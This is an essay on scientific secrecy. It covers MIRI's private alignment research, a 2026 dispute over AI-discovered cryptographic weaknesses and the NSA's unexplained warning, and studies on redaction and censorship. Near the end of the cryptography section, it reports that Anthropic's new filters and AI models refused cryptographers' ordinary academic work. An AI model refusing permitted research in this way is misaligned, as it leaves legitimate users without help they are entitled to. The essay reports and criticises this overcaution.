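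In a second model, where researchers searched for the best of many solutions, the secretive group beat a fully open community in only a little over half of the settings. The open group still did worse in almost all settings. Wu compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, because each group learns best when it alone keeps secrets, but both would do better if everyone shared than if nobody did.

So secrecy might have helped MIRI at other researchers' expense, but I doubt it helped much. Wu's secretive group gains because other people test the same options. MIRI was looking for an alternative to gradient descent while most of the field worked on gradient descent itself, so MIRI could learn little from other people's results about whether its own approach would work.

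### How the private project ended

In 2018 Soares wrote that nobody at MIRI expected the new research to die soon. By December 2019 MIRI felt it was making "steady progress" but was disappointed with the concrete results. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that the institute was scaling back the work.

MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) gives a fuller explanation from Soares. The private research he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether the theory was wrong, MIRI had carried it out badly or the problem was too hard. Slow progress was part of the reason for giving up, given how soon he thought very powerful AI might arrive. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project and others moved to different research.

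Soares had predicted that secrecy would speed up the research. The slow progress is some evidence against that prediction, but the work might have gone even more slowly in public.

The admission is fairly credible. MIRI had little to gain by telling supporters that its favourite project had failed, and it held no formal fundraiser that winter because its plans were unsettled. But Soares did not say which methods the researchers had tried or where they had failed, and apparently MIRI has not published a full technical account since.

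MIRI published other research during these years. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses considered. Hubinger compared 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI. However, MIRI warned that its public work was not representative of its research as a whole, so outsiders could not judge the private project by the quality of these papers.

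At least one specific result also stayed private. In 2018 Soares said he had solved the original version of the "tiling agents" problem, which asks how an AI could justify trusting a successor that reasons as it does. He promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually." MIRI called the paper forthcoming in its fundraising appeal that year, but did not include it among the public work it highlighted in 2020. The solution may well be correct, but without a paper, nobody outside MIRI could find a mistake in it or build on it.

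MIRI later gave up on alignment research as its main strategy. Its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) that the field was very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI turned to persuading governments and the public to stop the development of superhuman AI. In 2018 Soares had justified the secrecy partly by saying that MIRI was not trying to influence anyone and so had less need to explain itself, but the new strategy depended on persuading outsiders.

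### What donors could judge

MIRI launched a fundraiser four days after announcing the policy. According to MIRI (2018), the fundraiser brought in $946,981 from 345 donors, which exceeded the first target of $500,000 but fell short of the second, $1.2 million. Many people were evidently willing to fund research they would not see, though these figures don't show how many others stopped giving.

MIRI's secrecy made it harder to advise donors. *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity*, part of an annual comparison of organisations for donors, could discuss MIRI's public work on the theory of agents. In the 2019 edition, the reviewer objected that donors could not give money to people just because they said they were doing good things. MIRI might have been silent because its work was dangerous, because it had produced nothing worth publishing, or because its researchers enjoyed believing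 that they had exciting secrets. The reviewer pointed out that talented, isolated teams had often spent years on pointless work. Hiding the best research could also make the field look unproductive to people thinking of joining it.

A LessWrong member who had long recommended MIRI disagreed. He had never relied on other experts to check its research, because hardly any had tried. A few outsiders, such as Paul Christiano and Wei Dai, had engaged with the work while it was public, and had mostly said they did not see why it would succeed. He trusted MIRI because he thought its leaders had reasoned well about AI risk in general. He also noted that MIRI had been cautious for years, and had spent almost six months deciding whether to release logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved.

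This defence works only for people who already trust MIRI's leaders. Even its author wanted MIRI to publish a few clear results from time to time. Publishing can persuade sceptics. According to participants in the same discussion, the funder Open Philanthropy had thought poorly of MIRI's earlier work but made a substantial grant after it read and liked the logical induction paper.

They also disagreed about MIRI's annual reports. The supporter found it reassuring that MIRI admitted slow progress in 2019, since an organisation that wanted to mislead donors would have sounded more cheerful. The reviewer gave such statements little weight, because organisations differ in how optimistically they describe themselves. The supporter's view looks better in hindsight, because MIRI's next report was more pessimistic. But donors can't tell from a truthful report of slow progress whether the approach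 was ever likely to work. In its 2019 appeal, MIRI could offer only snapshots of some of its researchers' work, again with a warning that they might not be typical.

Large funders continued to support MIRI. In 2020 it received about $6.4 million, more than two-thirds of it from Open Philanthropy. Funders of that size can ask an organisation questions in private, which a person giving a few hundred dollars usually can't. Their support might have reassured small donors, but only if those donors knew what the funders had seen.

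### Secrecy between colleagues

When outsiders can't see research, colleagues have to find its mistakes, and Soares's argument for the policy assumed that people inside MIRI would talk to one another more freely. But Jessica Taylor, a researcher who had left MIRI in 2017, wrote in an October 2021 LessWrong post that many of her colleagues had been working on secret projects. She said researchers were told not to ask one another what they were working on, in case the question forced someone to reveal that their project was secret. According to her, they were supposed to go to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch.

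Some readers of the post recognised the atmosphere she described. Others objected to the post as a whole, which covered much more than research secrecy, and argued that she blamed MIRI for problems that had other causes.

Taylor's account is weak evidence about how the private project worked in 2019 and 2020, because it is one person's memory of events at least four years earlier and she left before MIRI announced the 2018 policy. Such a rule can also protect researchers who have promised to keep a secret from the awkwardness of a friend asking about it. But if she was right about the rule, it limited what colleagues could discuss with each other, while Soares wanted to remove barriers in researchers' own thinking. It also made MIRI more like the disconnected network that Zollman had warned against, in which a good result or a correction can't reach everyone who needs it.

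### Was secrecy to blame?

Soares did not list secrecy among the possible causes of the failure, but two that he did list, a flawed theory and poor execution, are mistakes outside experts sometimes catch. MIRI's researchers wrote much of their code in the programming language Haskell and drew on type theory, a branch of logic, so specialists elsewhere could have commented on at least part of the work.

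Few outside researchers would probably have corrected MIRI's private work if it had been published, so secrecy probably didn't prevent much correction. Soares complained in 2018 that most people looked at MIRI "kind of funny" when it was excited about a result, and that even people who had read its papers often misunderstood them. The sceptics who did engage had doubted MIRI's general approach but hadn't persuaded it to stop.

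No known open project with MIRI's aim has succeeded either. In 2020 MIRI's leaders were pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals they had seen, many of which other groups had developed in public. MIRI had also published much of its earlier work on the theory of agents, and that work had not produced a way to align powerful AI. MIRI's leaders were unusually gloomy, though, and researchers elsewhere were often more hopeful about their own methods.

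The project was also competing with systems built by gradient descent, which were improving rapidly. OpenAI announced GPT-2 three months after MIRI stopped publishing and GPT-3 the following year. An alternative foundation for AI would have had to arrive soon to be useful, and more openness from MIRI would not have slowed OpenAI down.

For these reasons I don't think we can attribute the failure to secrecy, but secrecy did reduce what others could learn from it. Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the underlying theory. If the theory was sound and MIRI had carried it out badly, another group could perhaps have finished the work. If the theory was wrong, a clear explanation could have saved others from trying it again. Soares could not tell which was true, and outsiders have had too little information to help him find out.

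Keeping the research private probably did little for safety, because developers built much more powerful AI without MIRI's ideas. That was hard to foresee in 2018. A method that fails to make AI safe might also still help someone make it more capable. MIRI could have reduced the harm from secrecy by setting a date to review what it had withheld, as Paul Keim suggested for the botulism sequence. The end of the project in December 2020 would have been a natural time for that review.

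## What happens when a flaw in encryption is announced but not described?

When MIRI kept its research private, it asked little of outsiders except donations. The US government asked more of them in December 2026, when it urged organisations to replace their encryption faster because of discoveries it would not describe. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American secrets, led the appeal. Almost fifty years earlier, it had tried to limit what academics published about codes.

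### The first dispute, 1977 to 1981

Governments did most serious work on codes in secret until 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography. It lets two people agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can tap. Mathematicians working for the British government had the same idea several years earlier, but the government kept it secret until 1997.

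In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which publishes journals and runs conferences. He warned that publishing cryptography research or presenting it at international meetings might break the law on arms exports. The NSA said he had written as a private citizen, but the letter worried universities. At MIT, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman delayed mailing their report on RSA, the first practical public-key system, for several months. At Stanford, Martin Hellman took legal advice and then gave his students' conference talks himself, because the university could defend a professor more easily than a student.

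In April 1978 the government went further and used a 1951 patent law to impose secrecy orders on two inventions, a cipher device by George Davida of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and a voice scrambler by Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle. An inventor who broke such an order risked prison. Both men protested publicly, and the government withdrew both orders within months.

The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then tried persuasion. In 1981, a study group of academics, university officials and an NSA lawyer recommended a voluntary system. Authors could send the NSA their papers before publication, the agency could ask for changes, and a committee would hear disputes. Davida, who was in the group, dissented. The int08h security blog post *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) describes the plan as an NSA bid for a standing committee to censor manuscripts. That makes it sound more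 compulsory than it was, since authors could ignore the agency's requests.

There is no well-known case of the review permanently stopping an important academic result, though an author who quietly dropped a paper would have left little trace. RSA was already in print, and researchers held the first annual Crypto conference in 1981.

In a better-known case in 1989, Xerox decided not to publish a paper on new ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle after the NSA objected. Someone with a copy passed it to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online. Within about two years, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir found attacks on two of Merkle's designs. If the paper had stayed private, Xerox might have gone on trusting those designs.

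The government also restricted encryption software, which it treated as a munition in the 1990s. As int08h recounts, it investigated Phil Zimmermann for three years after his program PGP spread overseas. Another programmer, Phil Karn, could export a printed book of encryption code but needed a licence to send the same code on a floppy disk. The government eased the rules in 2000.

### Why cryptographers attack ciphers in public

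Designers can seldom prove that a cipher is secure. Their best evidence is usually that many capable people have tried to break it and failed, so unpublished attempts, whether they succeed or fail, do not help anyone else judge it. For this reason the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American civilian standards, chose its newest ciphers through an open process over several years. In 2022 two researchers broke SIKE, one of the remaining candidates, in about an hour on an ordinary computer.

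In 1974, the IBM designers of DES, an earlier American standard, discovered a powerful method of attack. They strengthened the cipher against it but kept the method secret at the NSA's request. Biham and Shamir rediscovered it and published it around 1990. For roughly 16 years, designers elsewhere built ciphers without knowing about the method, and some of these turned out to be weak against it. Outsiders also suspected the NSA of planting a weakness in DES because nobody would explain certain tables in the cipher, which were in fact part of the defence.

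The suspicion had some basis, because the NSA did put a backdoor into a later random number generator, as Cook (2026) points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*. Cryptographers therefore also distrusted a set of elliptic curves that NIST had published in 2000, because the NSA had supplied the numbers that generated them. According to Cook, researchers at Anthropic lifted that suspicion only in October 2026. Two months later, the guessing centred on one of those curves, P-256.

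### The lattice papers

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published mathematical results that its AI had found about lattice cryptography. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given position can be extremely hard, and designers build encryption so that an eavesdropper would have to solve a problem of this kind. NIST's main new post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, both use lattices. They are meant to withstand large quantum computers, which could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography if anyone builds them.

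The standards use structured lattices, which repeat an algebraic pattern to make encryption more efficient. Anthropic's model found a way for a quantum computer to exploit that pattern. For a fixed number of repeating blocks, the computation the attack needs grows roughly like n raised to a multiple of log n, where n is the size of each block. Doubling n from 256 to 512 raises n^(log₂ n) from 2^64 to 2^81, while 2^n rises from 2^256 to 2^512.

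Those numbers show how the required computation grows, but the actual amount is far greater. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers serving in a personal capacity, estimated that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the weakest versions of the standards. The stronger versions add blocks but keep n fixed at 256, so they do not increase the parameter whose growth would help the attack most.

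Anthropic had sent the results to several of the panel's members on 16 November, and the panel published CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the same day as the papers. The panel advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards, since the older systems are much easier for a quantum computer to break. It also expected others to improve the attack soon, and asked NIST to standardise alternatives built on different mathematics.

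Some panel members had a stake in the answer. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, for example, had helped design both standards. But anyone who distrusted the panel could read the papers. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse* that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase did its own assessment before the NSA's warning and told customers that the result did not affect the signatures Bitcoin uses.

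Publication did not prevent all confusion. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), security experts reacted angrily to Anthropic's announcement, pointing out that useful quantum computers were years away and that RSA was unaffected. Anthropic had written that the findings had no practical consequences for today's systems, though they lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. The argument was about how much attention the findings deserved, and people could check the published findings for themselves.

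The lattice attack was also easy to publish because nobody could use it. This limits its value as a guide to the discoveries that followed, which may have been more dangerous.

### The warning of 2 December

Two days later the NSA told the owners of America's most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It explained, without naming an algorithm, that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, and that these discoveries and quantum computing together presented "a significant threat". On the same day the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House cyber office said jointly, again without naming an algorithm, that the discoveries did "not present an immediate and widespread threat".

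The two messages are compatible, because an attack could be so expensive that only a few governments could afford it, which would worry the NSA more than an online shop. But people had to work this out for themselves, and those who seemed to know more gave different advice. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said the government had briefed his company, and he told people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. He later retreated to advising people to "follow the NSA guidelines", according to *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026). Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the warnings.

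NIST, which is responsible for the civilian standards, might have settled the matter, but its one statement, on 3 December, also named no algorithm. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy researcher Soghoian (2026) noted that NIST expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards only after assessing the research Anthropic had reported, which seemed to mean the lattice papers. The statement did not appear to address the private discoveries.

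Many people confused the two sets of findings. On 2 December Matishak and Martin could not tell whether the agencies meant the lattice research. Tangermann wrote of an "imminent threat", although the agencies had denied an immediate one. Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026) called the warning a quantum one, although the new element came from AI companies.

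On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI partly clarified this in a joint statement. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had told the government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose. They still did not name any algorithm, and they withheld their methods and the exact discovery dates.

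People confused the announced flaw with the lattice papers for about three days. The confusion was shorter for those who read *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), which distinguished the two in Fortune on 4 December. Shafi Goldwasser is a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT who also co-founded an encryption company.

### Reading the NSA's list

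Experts tried to identify the weak algorithm from the NSA's technical guidance, much as Flerov had drawn conclusions from the gaps in American physics journals. The agency told operators to record which algorithms their systems used and to look for any that were not on its approved lists, such as "elliptic curves other than P-384 or P-521".

Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, gave the most influential reading within hours. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography library of the programming language Go, concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". These include P-256 and Curve25519, which secure most web connections that have not yet moved to post-quantum encryption. He had several reasons:

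- The NSA's wording covered both of these curves, and also pairing-based cryptography, which mostly uses groups of about the same size.
- It did not flag RSA, and it allowed 3,072-bit RSA or the larger curve P-384 as a stopgap.
- It did not mention any advance in building quantum computers, so the new attack probably runs on ordinary ones.
- It permitted a widely available combination of Curve25519 with ML-KEM, contrary to its earlier advice, which suggested that it was in a hurry.

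Others thought the list proved less. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi considered the absence of P-256 weak evidence of a new break, because the NSA had dropped it from its own suite a decade earlier. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, added that the agency usually approves only one algorithm in each family and so leaves out good ones. Matishak and Martin noted that the guidance contains no claim that the listed algorithms are broken or weakened.

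This is a fair objection to Valsorda's first reason, because the NSA would have left out the same curves if the weakness lay elsewhere. A process of elimination supports the inference better. Something in current use is weaker than people believed. The companies ruled out the post-quantum standards, and the NSA is unlikely to recommend RSA or P-384, even briefly, if it thinks they are badly damaged. That leaves mainly the smaller curves among widely used public-key systems. P-384 might also be weakened but still be strong enough for a few years.

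Later reports suggested the same thing. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the security writer Schneier (2026) said he had heard from "a reliable source" that someone had broken P-256. On 7 December, The New York Times named elliptic curves as an area of concern. Google's Chrome team announced that from 15 March 2027 the browser would distrust P-256 keys belonging to certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites' identities. The team may have known something, or it may have been following the NSA's advice like everyone else, so reports that seem to agree may all rest on the same reading of one document.

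Schneier also warned that cryptographers call a cipher broken when it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can use the attack. The best publicly known attack on P-256 with ordinary computers takes about 2^128 steps. If a new attack took 2^100 steps, it would be about 270 million times faster, and cryptographers would call the curve broken. But a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to complete it. If the attack took 2^64 steps, the same machine would need 18 seconds. Nobody outside the small group that has seen the details can say where in this range the discovery falls.

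The NSA could hardly have avoided giving clues. Operators need to know which systems to replace, and any list precise enough to help them also shows attackers where to look. A mathematician able to find a new attack on elliptic curves could certainly understand the clues in an NSA advisory, so withholding the name probably hurt ordinary administrators more than it hindered capable adversaries. Withholding the method is easier to defend, because someone who knows that an attack exists still has to do much of the work of finding it.

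### Bitcoin and the rush to replace

Bitcoin's owners prove ownership with signatures from a 256-bit elliptic curve, so investors had reason to worry. The price fell by more than 10% on 3 December to under $51,000, its lowest since August 2024. James Butterfill of the investment firm CoinShares attributed much of the selling to the NSA's call, according to Inquisitr. Mawson (2026), in *Bitcoin buckles as AI rattles encryption*, quotes an analysis that adds other causes: a $6.3 billion theft from the exchange Binance in October, uncertain regulation and expectations of tighter monetary policy. Those causes help explain why Bitcoin had lost about 40% in the year, but they explain less well why it dropped the day after the warning.

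After the lattice papers, Coinbase could tell its customers exactly what was safe. Nobody could do that with confidence after the NSA's warning, and investors had to price a weakness without knowing how serious it was. It is too early to call the fall in prices an overreaction.

The warning made organisations move faster. In June an executive order had given federal agencies until 2030 to protect their most important systems with post-quantum key exchange, until 2031 for signatures, and until 2035 to finish. In December Anthropic and OpenAI moved their deadline from several years away to the first half of 2027. Google and Mozilla sped up their plans, eight large technology companies endorsed the government's advice, and NIST promised an earlier date for retiring old algorithms.

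An announcement without details was therefore enough to get large companies to act, although some had private information that others lacked. Smaller organisations were worse off. A company that used P-256 and could not yet adopt ML-DSA might sensibly have switched to 3,072-bit RSA, as the NSA allowed. But if it had listened to Prince's first advice, it would have thought RSA was unsafe too. Soghoian feared that a rushed repeat of the year 2000 computer upgrades, without the years of planning and testing, could itself take important systems offline.

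### The reported pause

On 6 December Reuters reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. The report, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), relies on two anonymous sources. They said Google's work had almost stopped in November, and one said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. The Information had already reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematics that might break encryption and had warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

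The sources also said the NSA had proposed rules to the companies. People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the NSA would see significant findings first, and companies would limit what customers could do to find weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them.

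The NSA replied on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". It said it was helping the companies protect themselves from foreign spies, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms to defend* (2026). But DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the agency did not say whether it had asked them to pause or narrow their research, which was the main claim. Soghoian overstated the evidence when he wrote that the NSA had "imposed" a shutdown, since Reuters' sources described a request.

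OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seemed comfortable with government control. On a podcast released the same day as the Reuters report, he said the government had "correctly" decided that it should determine how such work is done and "who sees what when". The emphasis was different in the joint statement from OpenAI and Anthropic, which defended testing models' cryptographic abilities and cited Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

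If the reports are right, the NSA has more influence now than in 1981. It needed the cooperation of every academic who might publish then, but much of the most powerful research now depends on models controlled by three companies, which can also decide what academics do with them. By 8 December Anthropic had forbidden customers to use Claude to develop better attacks on widely used cryptography or to solve the mathematical problems behind it. The ban covers even security professionals Anthropic has vetted. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026) quotes the company's warning that its filters may also block the design of new cryptography and some research in number theory.

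Anthropic expected the change to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions with its Opus models. That figure covers all users, few of whom are cryptographers, so the share of cryptographers' sessions affected could be higher. Paul Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, had already heard from colleagues that AI models had refused to help them with ordinary academic work.

### Time to replace systems

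The case for withholding the method is that a mathematical flaw can't be fixed in days, as a software bug can. Replacing an algorithm means changing browsers, servers, certificates and equipment that may stay in use for twenty years. If the companies published a practical attack now, criminals could use it long before most organisations had finished those changes. Even Goldwasser, who opposes slowing research, thinks researchers should disclose such results carefully when defenders need time.

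Delaying the description of a flaw protects signatures better than messages already sent. Organisations can avoid forged signatures by replacing their signature keys before an attacker learns the method. But the NSA says adversaries are already recording encrypted traffic to read later, and new encryption cannot protect those recordings. Secrecy can only postpone the day when someone reads them. Steven Bellovin of Columbia University observes in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that this matters less for shopping orders than for government secrets, some of which the NSA wants to keep for 75 years or more.

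Pausing research is harder to justify, because it also stops defenders from learning what else is weak. Soghoian told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math", and expected foreign companies to do the work that Americans could not. In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, written for a technology policy think tank, Castro (2026) argues that limits would leave American consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. Grubbs adds that engineers need AI to find which systems the new attacks affect and to design replacements.

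How long a pause can help depends on how far behind others are. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models were 90 days behind. If that is right, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, guessed that Chinese open models would take closer to 12 months to make the same discoveries, in which case the pause has used up about a sixth. These are guesses about models in general, and a team that concentrates on elliptic curves could be faster.

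Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, nevertheless supported letting the government decide. He thought a pause could gain between a few months and a year or two, and might be worth it if the consequences of a break were bad enough. But he acknowledged that nobody would know in advance what was going to fail, and that several systems might be broken in quick succession if the companies later resumed work.

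Secrecy also hides failed attacks, which are valuable in cryptography. CIRG had asked AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent. If administrators knew that strong models had worked on RSA for months and made no progress, they would have a much better reason to rely on it as a stopgap. At present they have to infer that from the NSA's recommendation of RSA.

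Soghoian proposed briefing independent cryptographers and letting them talk, with NIST, not the NSA, speaking for the government. As he understood it, the people who knew the details had promised secrecy and risked losing access if they spoke. An outside panel could have told the public how serious the weakness was without publishing the attack. CIRG had produced such an assessment of the lattice papers in two weeks.

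### What outsiders still do not know

By 8 December the public claims rested on very different kinds of evidence.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| AI companies found weaknesses in cryptography now in use | Anthropic, OpenAI and US agencies confirmed it |
| NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected | Anthropic and OpenAI stated it |
| The weakness concerns 256-bit elliptic curves | Valsorda and others inferred it; Schneier had an unnamed source for P-256 |
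| The attack needs no quantum computer | Valsorda inferred it |
| Three companies paused research at the NSA's request | Reuters had two anonymous sources; the NSA did not address it |
| The NSA already knew of the weakness | Speculation |

The last claim comes from people such as Wang (2026), who suspects in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* that the NSA stopped recommending 256-bit curves in 2015 because it could attack them. The NSA said publicly at the time that it was preparing for quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses "have always existed", which is true of any mathematical fact and is not evidence of who found them first. Soghoian concluded that only people with access to classified information could answer the question. The NSA's record with the backdoored random number generator makes its silence harder to trust, even if it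 has nothing to hide.

It is also unclear whether the two companies found the same weakness. If they did, each has in effect replicated the other's result, which would be strong evidence that the result is correct. The practical danger depends on what an attack would need, and int08h lists several possibilities. An attack might need only a public key, or it might need many signatures from one device, or a huge table that an attacker computes once and reuses. The first would threaten nearly everyone who uses the curve, while the second would threaten far fewer people.

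Neither the companies nor the government has said when they will publish the methods. Outsiders do not know the dates of discovery, so they cannot work out how long they went unwarned. Axios reported that the companies and the government had been discussing the subject since the summer, so the silence before 2 December probably lasted at least two months.

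## Do people trust experts more or less when information is withheld?

Large companies hurried to follow the unexplained encryption warning of December 2026, while some commentators suspected that the NSA had known about the weakness for years. In experiments too, secrecy can make information seem more valuable but also make people suspect whoever keeps the secret. Nearly all the participants were students or members of the public, though, and apparently nobody has tested how scientists react when colleagues withhold a dangerous result.

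### The appeal of a secret document

*The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2013) reports three experiments on American foreign policy. In the first, people gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates.

The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes another of the experiments. Participants read two documents from 1995 about whether the United States should stop Belarus from selling fighter jets to Peru. The State Department's document supported intervention and the National Security Council's opposed it. The researchers told some participants that the first document had been classified, and told others that the second had been. On average, people thought the information was better when they believed it had been secret. The documents' content can't explain the difference, because each one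 was described as classified to some participants and not to others.

Secret information is sometimes better, especially in strategic matters, according to the intelligence blog Sources and Methods (2013), so people may have good reason to value it more highly. But Van Boven and Judd wrote in The New York Times that people also inflate its value "simply because it is secret".

Participants in the experiments could read the secret documents, while most people who heard about the encryption weakness could not read the attack. The participants were therefore more like reviewers with restricted access, such as the biosecurity board members who read the bird flu manuscripts. Such reviewers might overrate what they read because few others can see it. But METR's reviewers thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after reading the company's internal report, so secrecy doesn't always have this effect.

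### Black boxes on a page

In 1996 TWA Flight 800 exploded soon after leaving New York, killing all 230 people on board. Investigators concluded that fuel vapour in a tank had ignited. Some people believe that the US Navy accidentally hit the plane with a missile and that the government is covering it up.

In *Classified or Coverup?*, Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues (2021) used this theory to test the effect of redaction on 2,524 people recruited online. One group read three official documents that supported the fuel-tank explanation. Another read the same documents with black boxes added over blank space, so text seemed to be missing although none was. A control group read recipes.

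Everyone then rated several statements about the crash on a scale from 1 to 6, where higher numbers mean stronger belief in a conspiracy. The control group averaged 2.60, readers of the clean documents 2.32, and readers of the documents with boxes 2.52. The boxes raised belief by only 0.15 standard deviations, but that cancelled about 70% of the documents' corrective effect. The remaining effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

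A second experiment gave similar results. People inclined to believe in conspiracies reacted no more strongly to the redactions than other people did. Nyhan and colleagues also found that the lack of a stated reason for the redactions did not seem to explain the effect.

The experiment resembles a company's redacted safety report more than a redacted scientific paper. Officials had published the crash documents to reassure people, some of whom already suspected wrongdoing. The bird flu and botulism papers warned of a danger, so readers had less reason to think that the missing parts hid misconduct. The participants' suspicion was also mistaken, because the experiment was designed so that the boxes hid nothing. Readers who suspected that Anthropic had cut unfavourable examples from its August risk report would have been right.

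### Wanting what someone has banned

People who lose the freedom to hear or do something often want it more, which psychologists call reactance. Worchel, Arnold and Baker (1975), in *The Effects of Censorship on Attitude Change*, tested this on 194 psychology students at the University of North Carolina. An experimenter told some students they would hear a recorded speech arguing that police should never be allowed on campus, which most students disagreed with, and told others the speech would argue that mixed dormitories were good for university life, which most agreed with.

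The experimenter then said that he could not play the tape because an outside group had objected. The group was either the campus YM-YWCA, which students liked, or the John Birch Society, a far-right group they disliked. Half the students also heard that the group had just completed a two-year study of the subject, which made it seem more expert.

In seven of the eight combinations, censorship made students want to hear the speech more. On a scale from 1 (very much) to 21 (very little), these seven averaged between 4.8 and 5.9, compared with 10.5 for students who expected to hear the dormitory speech and knew of no censorship. Students who knew of the censorship also moved towards the opinion in the speech, though they had never heard it. On the police question, where 1 meant full agreement and 21 full disagreement, the average went from 16.4 to between 11 and 12.4.

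The exception occurred when the YM-YWCA, as a liked and expert censor, banned a speech that students already disagreed with. Their interest fell to an average of 13.9, and they liked the YM-YWCA no less. Its popularity dropped in the other three combinations in which it was the censor. The evidence for this exception is weak because it comes from six small groups of students. The ban on Roko's basilisk met the same conditions for many LessWrong members, but not for outsiders who already distrusted Yudkowsky.

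Worchel and colleagues inferred that censors gain little by explaining themselves, because students in the exceptional case did not think the censor's reasons were any better. But the experiment did not compare good reasons with bad ones, and nobody told the students that the speech could get people killed.

They also describe a 1973 experiment by Worchel and Arnold on a subject about which students had no strong opinion. Censorship again raised interest, whether or not students liked the censor. In one version, the experimenter said he would ignore the censor and play the taped speech anyway. Students who liked the censor then became less interested in the speech and less inclined to agree with it. A respected expert who advises against an idea may therefore persuade more people if they remain free to look at it.

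Outside the laboratory, a ban can spread other forbidden material without making its target more popular. The Chinese government blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. In a sample of posts tagged with places in mainland China, the average number of daily Instagram users fell from 6,368 to 3,376, so there was no Streisand effect for Instagram itself.

But the 53% who remained needed a virtual private network (VPN), software that gets around the block. One VPN app rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth among Chinese iPhone downloads. VPNs also opened sites that China had blocked for years, and the rate at which people in mainland China created Twitter accounts rose by more than 600% that day. Almost 80% of the accounts these new users followed first belonged to entertainers, artists or athletes, but within a day the new users were mentioning Hong Kong politics about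 as often as established users did. Views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages also rose sharply, including pages on the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. People who tag their location are not typical of all users, but download rankings and Wikipedia views do not depend on tagging.

Access alone may change little. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave people in China free access to the uncensored internet and found that they did not start looking for politically sensitive information. Temporarily encouraging them to read it had a lasting effect. Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China*, found that a crisis can also motivate people to seek such information.

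These results apply better to a banned topic than to a redacted paper. Forum members can continue a banned discussion on another website, but biologists have no similar way to recover a redacted gene sequence that only one laboratory has.

### Admitting drawbacks and doubts

Health officials often choose between reassuring people in vague terms and openly describing a treatment's drawbacks. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) compared these approaches in preregistered experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Openness about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to accept it but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to accept the vaccine, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

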